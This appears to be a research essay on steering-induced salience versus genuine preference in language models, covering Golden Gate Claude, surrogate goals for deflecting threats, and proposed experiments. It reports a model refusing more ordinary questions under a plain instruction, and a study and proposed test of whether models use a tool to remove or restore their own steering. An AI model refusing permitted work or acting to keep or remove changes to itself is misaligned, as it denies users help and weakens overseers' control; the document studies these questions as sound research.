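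As a control, they steered the models with directions for three ordinary contrasts (indoor and outdoor, large and small, fast and slow), at the same strength as the valence directions. In the five models that responded to valence, these directions shifted the choice between zones less than valence did. Some shifted it the same way whether the steering was positive or negative, which suggests a general bias against steered zones. The Golden Gate Bridge seems closer to "outdoor" than to "contentment", so a model that had read about one zone with the bridge feature amplified would probably show only a weak preference for that zone. Nobody has tested this, though, and a famous landmark may have more pleasant associations than the outdoors in general.

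Even the valence result may not show what a model wants for itself. Berg and Kaiser asked the models which zone a person called Sam, who had visited neither, would choose. Steering shifted these predictions at least as much as it shifted the models' own choices. The models may have stored a judgement that a zone was good, which they could apply to anyone, rather than a record of having liked it there.

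The link between valence and choice also seems to come from training. It was nearly absent in the base version of OLMo-2 and appeared mainly when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, although the valence direction existed before then. A bridge feature is therefore less likely to control choices by default, since ordinary assistant training would not obviously link bridges with better answers.

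### A worked example

The following illustration uses invented numbers to show how salience and preference strength can come apart. An agent picks the answer with the highest value of

h + w·g

where h is how helpful the answer is, g is how much it serves the target, and w is the weight the agent puts on the target. A plain recipe scores h = 10 and g = 0. A recipe with a bridge in it is slightly worse as a recipe, so h = 9, but if mentioning the bridge counts as serving it, g = 1. The plain recipe is worth 10 and the other 9 + w, so the bridge intrudes once w exceeds 1.

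Now suppose the target is the physical condition of the bridge. A recipe doesn't affect that, so g is the same for both versions and the weight adds the same amount to each. The plain recipe therefore scores higher however large w is.

The table compares an agent that counts mentions with one that counts repairs and cares four times as much about its target. Both also face a question about how to spend some money:

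| Answer | Counts mentions, w = 2 | Counts repairs, w = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain recipe, h = 10 | 10 | **10** |
| Recipe with a bridge in it, h = 9 | **11** | 9 |
| Ordinary advice on spending, h = 10 | **10** | 10 |
| Advice to pay for bridge repairs, h = 5 | 7 | **13** |

The agent with the weaker preference puts a bridge in the recipe, while the agent with the stronger one gives up half of its helpfulness to get the bridge repaired. Someone who read only their recipes would conclude that the first agent was obsessed with the bridge and the second indifferent to it. A strong preference brings its target into unrelated text only when easy chances to serve that target are common. Most people would give up a lot to keep both kidneys, but they rarely mention kidneys in unrelated conversations.

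Golden Gate Claude's pretzel recipe is evidence against the idea that the model is an agent that puts a very large weight on how often it mentions the bridge. Such an agent should try to mention the bridge often while losing as little helpfulness as possible, for example by following a good recipe with a paragraph praising the bridge. The model instead put bricks and seawater in the ingredients, which ruined the recipe without gaining any extra mentions. This looks more like confusion between two subjects than a choice to sacrifice the recipe for the bridge, although a poor planner with a real preference might also write such an answer.

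### Surrogate goals

The distinction has a practical use in a proposal for making threats less harmful. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's page *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work there in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term "surrogate goal" in the first published post about it, in 2017.

In Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, an agent called Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive. Bob might therefore threaten to kill her unless she pays him. To prevent this, Alice adds a meaningless goal to her existing ones and comes to care strongly that nobody creates a platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 cm. If her original utility function is U and the new goal is V, she now maximises

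U′ = U + V

Bob can now threaten to create the platinum sphere instead. Alice may still pay, so the change doesn't protect her money. But if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he creates the sphere and nobody dies.

For this to work, Alice must respond to a threat to create the sphere as strongly as she would to a death threat. If she responded less strongly, Bob would go back to threatening her life, and if she responded more strongly, extortion would become more profitable. Baumann wants the change to leave threats as attractive as before, and warns that making them less attractive could lead threateners to punish Alice for the change. Bob must also believe that Alice really cares about spheres. Baumann's follow-up, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, adds the obstacle of private information, since both sides may be unsure exactly how attractive each kind of threat is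 to the other.

The sphere's odd size is meant to keep the rest of Alice's behaviour the same. Spheres of that diameter almost never occur, so V is the same for almost everything she might do. This matches the case in the worked example where g is equal for both recipes and no weight produces intrusion. Baumann also suggests a dormant version, in which Alice minds a sphere only if someone makes it to carry out a threat.

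In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to build this into language models, with burning money as the surrogate. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a matching surrogate threat. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about him in the ordinary version, and to burn the same amount of its own money in the surrogate version. The model should give in to both threats equally often.

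They compared a plain instruction, fine-tuning, and a three-step method. In the three-step method, the model first decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat. If so, the model rewrites the threat as the corresponding ordinary one in a new conversation, then answers the rewritten threat in another new conversation that needn't mention surrogate goals.

They also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which the model could prevent money from burning although nobody was making a threat, and measured how much each method changed its decisions. The figures are rough conversions from squared differences:

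| Method | Match between responses to the two threats | Change in decisions when there is no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps | Close to the best | At most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Plain instruction, with written reasoning | Much worse | A little over 5 points |
| Plain instruction, without written reasoning | Much worse | More than 10 points |

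The fine-tuned models in the last column also received the plain instruction, so fine-tuning may not account for the whole change. Fine-tuning and the three-step method hardly changed scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Some models scored much lower with the plain instruction, including Claude 3 Opus, whose scores seem to have dropped mostly because it refused more questions.

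The three-step method suggests that a surrogate goal may not have to be something the model values. The model that decides whether to give in receives only the ordinary threat and has no reason to care about burning money, so the right behaviour comes from the translation. On Chalmers's broad notion of a goal, the model and the surrounding software together might still count as having one, as a thermostat does, even though neither has it alone.

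### Is Golden Gate Claude a warning?

A designer of surrogate goals could reasonably find the demo worrying. Like Alice's sphere, the bridge was an arbitrary target made artificially important, and the model could no longer explain rugby. A surrogate goal needs a large weight, and adding that weight crudely may make the target salient everywhere. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can act like a weak constant push, and OpenAI's goblins spread beyond the personality whose reward had favoured them. Some leakage also happens with an actual surrogate goal, which changed decisions in Oesterheld and colleagues' scenarios without threats.

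A more general concern is that people tend to notice and talk about what they care about, and language models learn from what people write. Training a model to care about platinum spheres might therefore teach it to talk like a person who cares about them, and such a person would probably bring them up in unrelated conversations.

The opposing argument is that the demo measured something different. Anthropic raised the activity of a concept, while a surrogate goal needs a particular response to the proposition that someone will create a sphere unless Alice pays. The clamp was also active on every token, whereas Baumann's target almost never comes up and can also be dormant.

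Oesterheld and colleagues trained such a response very differently, through fine-tuning. In two of their three main variants, they paired surrogate threats with answers that a model had given to the ordinary threats, and these answers never discussed surrogate goals. Trained this way, the restaurant owner's agent would have learned to respond to a threat of burning money by reasoning about rumours. This kind of training is unlikely to make a model mention burning money in a recipe.

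The second argument is stronger about the design. A surrogate goal needs a strong preference and low salience. In Golden Gate Claude, the bridge was highly salient, and the strength of any preference for it is unknown. The demo is still a fair warning against installing such a goal through constant amplification, or treating frequent talk about a target as a sign that the goal is in place. Frequent talk would also be poor evidence for Bob, who needs to know how much Alice would give up to prevent a sphere.

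### Measurements that would decide

The simplest test of the clamp would offer the model some options that help the bridge and others that harm it. For example, the model could choose between a donation to repair the bridge and a donation to a library, then between a donation to demolish the bridge and the same donation to the library. A model drawn to any mention of the bridge should favour the bridge option both times, while a model that values the bridge should choose the repairs and reject the demolition. Experimenters could then increase the library donation until the model stopped choosing the repairs, and compare that amount with the amount at which the unclamped model switches.

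The clamp would have to be weak enough for the model still to understand the options. Berg and Kaiser avoided part of this problem by switching the steering off before the model chose. Gilg and colleagues' probe could provide a further check if someone trained one for the clamped model's family. If the probe's score rose for tasks that benefit the bridge but not for tasks that harm it, that would suggest the clamp had changed how the model evaluates tasks as well as what it talks about.

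In another experiment, Berg and Kaiser gave OLMo-2 a tool for clearing the steering from its next response. It used the tool on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering, 7% under random steering and 4% to 5% under positive steering. Repeating this with Golden Gate Claude would show whether it acts to keep its fixation. If it removed the bridge signal no more often than a randomly steered model removed its own, that would be weak evidence of indifference. It would be much harder to describe the model as merely distracted if it kept switching the signal back on.

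Tests that use threats also need a control. In preliminary trials, Oesterheld and colleagues found that even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to add instructions against doing so. If Golden Gate Claude paid someone not to paint the bridge grey, that would be little evidence that it valued the bridge unless it also refused to pay when the same person threatened something irrelevant, such as baking pineapple pizzas.

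The decisive experiment on surrogate goals would install the same target in one model at several strengths and by several methods. At each setting, researchers would measure how often the model gives in to surrogate, ordinary and irrelevant threats, and how often it mentions the target when answering unrelated questions. If mentions rose whenever surrogate threats became as effective as ordinary ones, Golden Gate Claude would be a warning about the design itself. If some methods made the two kinds of threat equally effective without increasing mentions, the demo would be evidence only about salience. Oesterheld and colleagues have measured responses to threats, but they don't report how often burning money came up in answers to unrelated questions.
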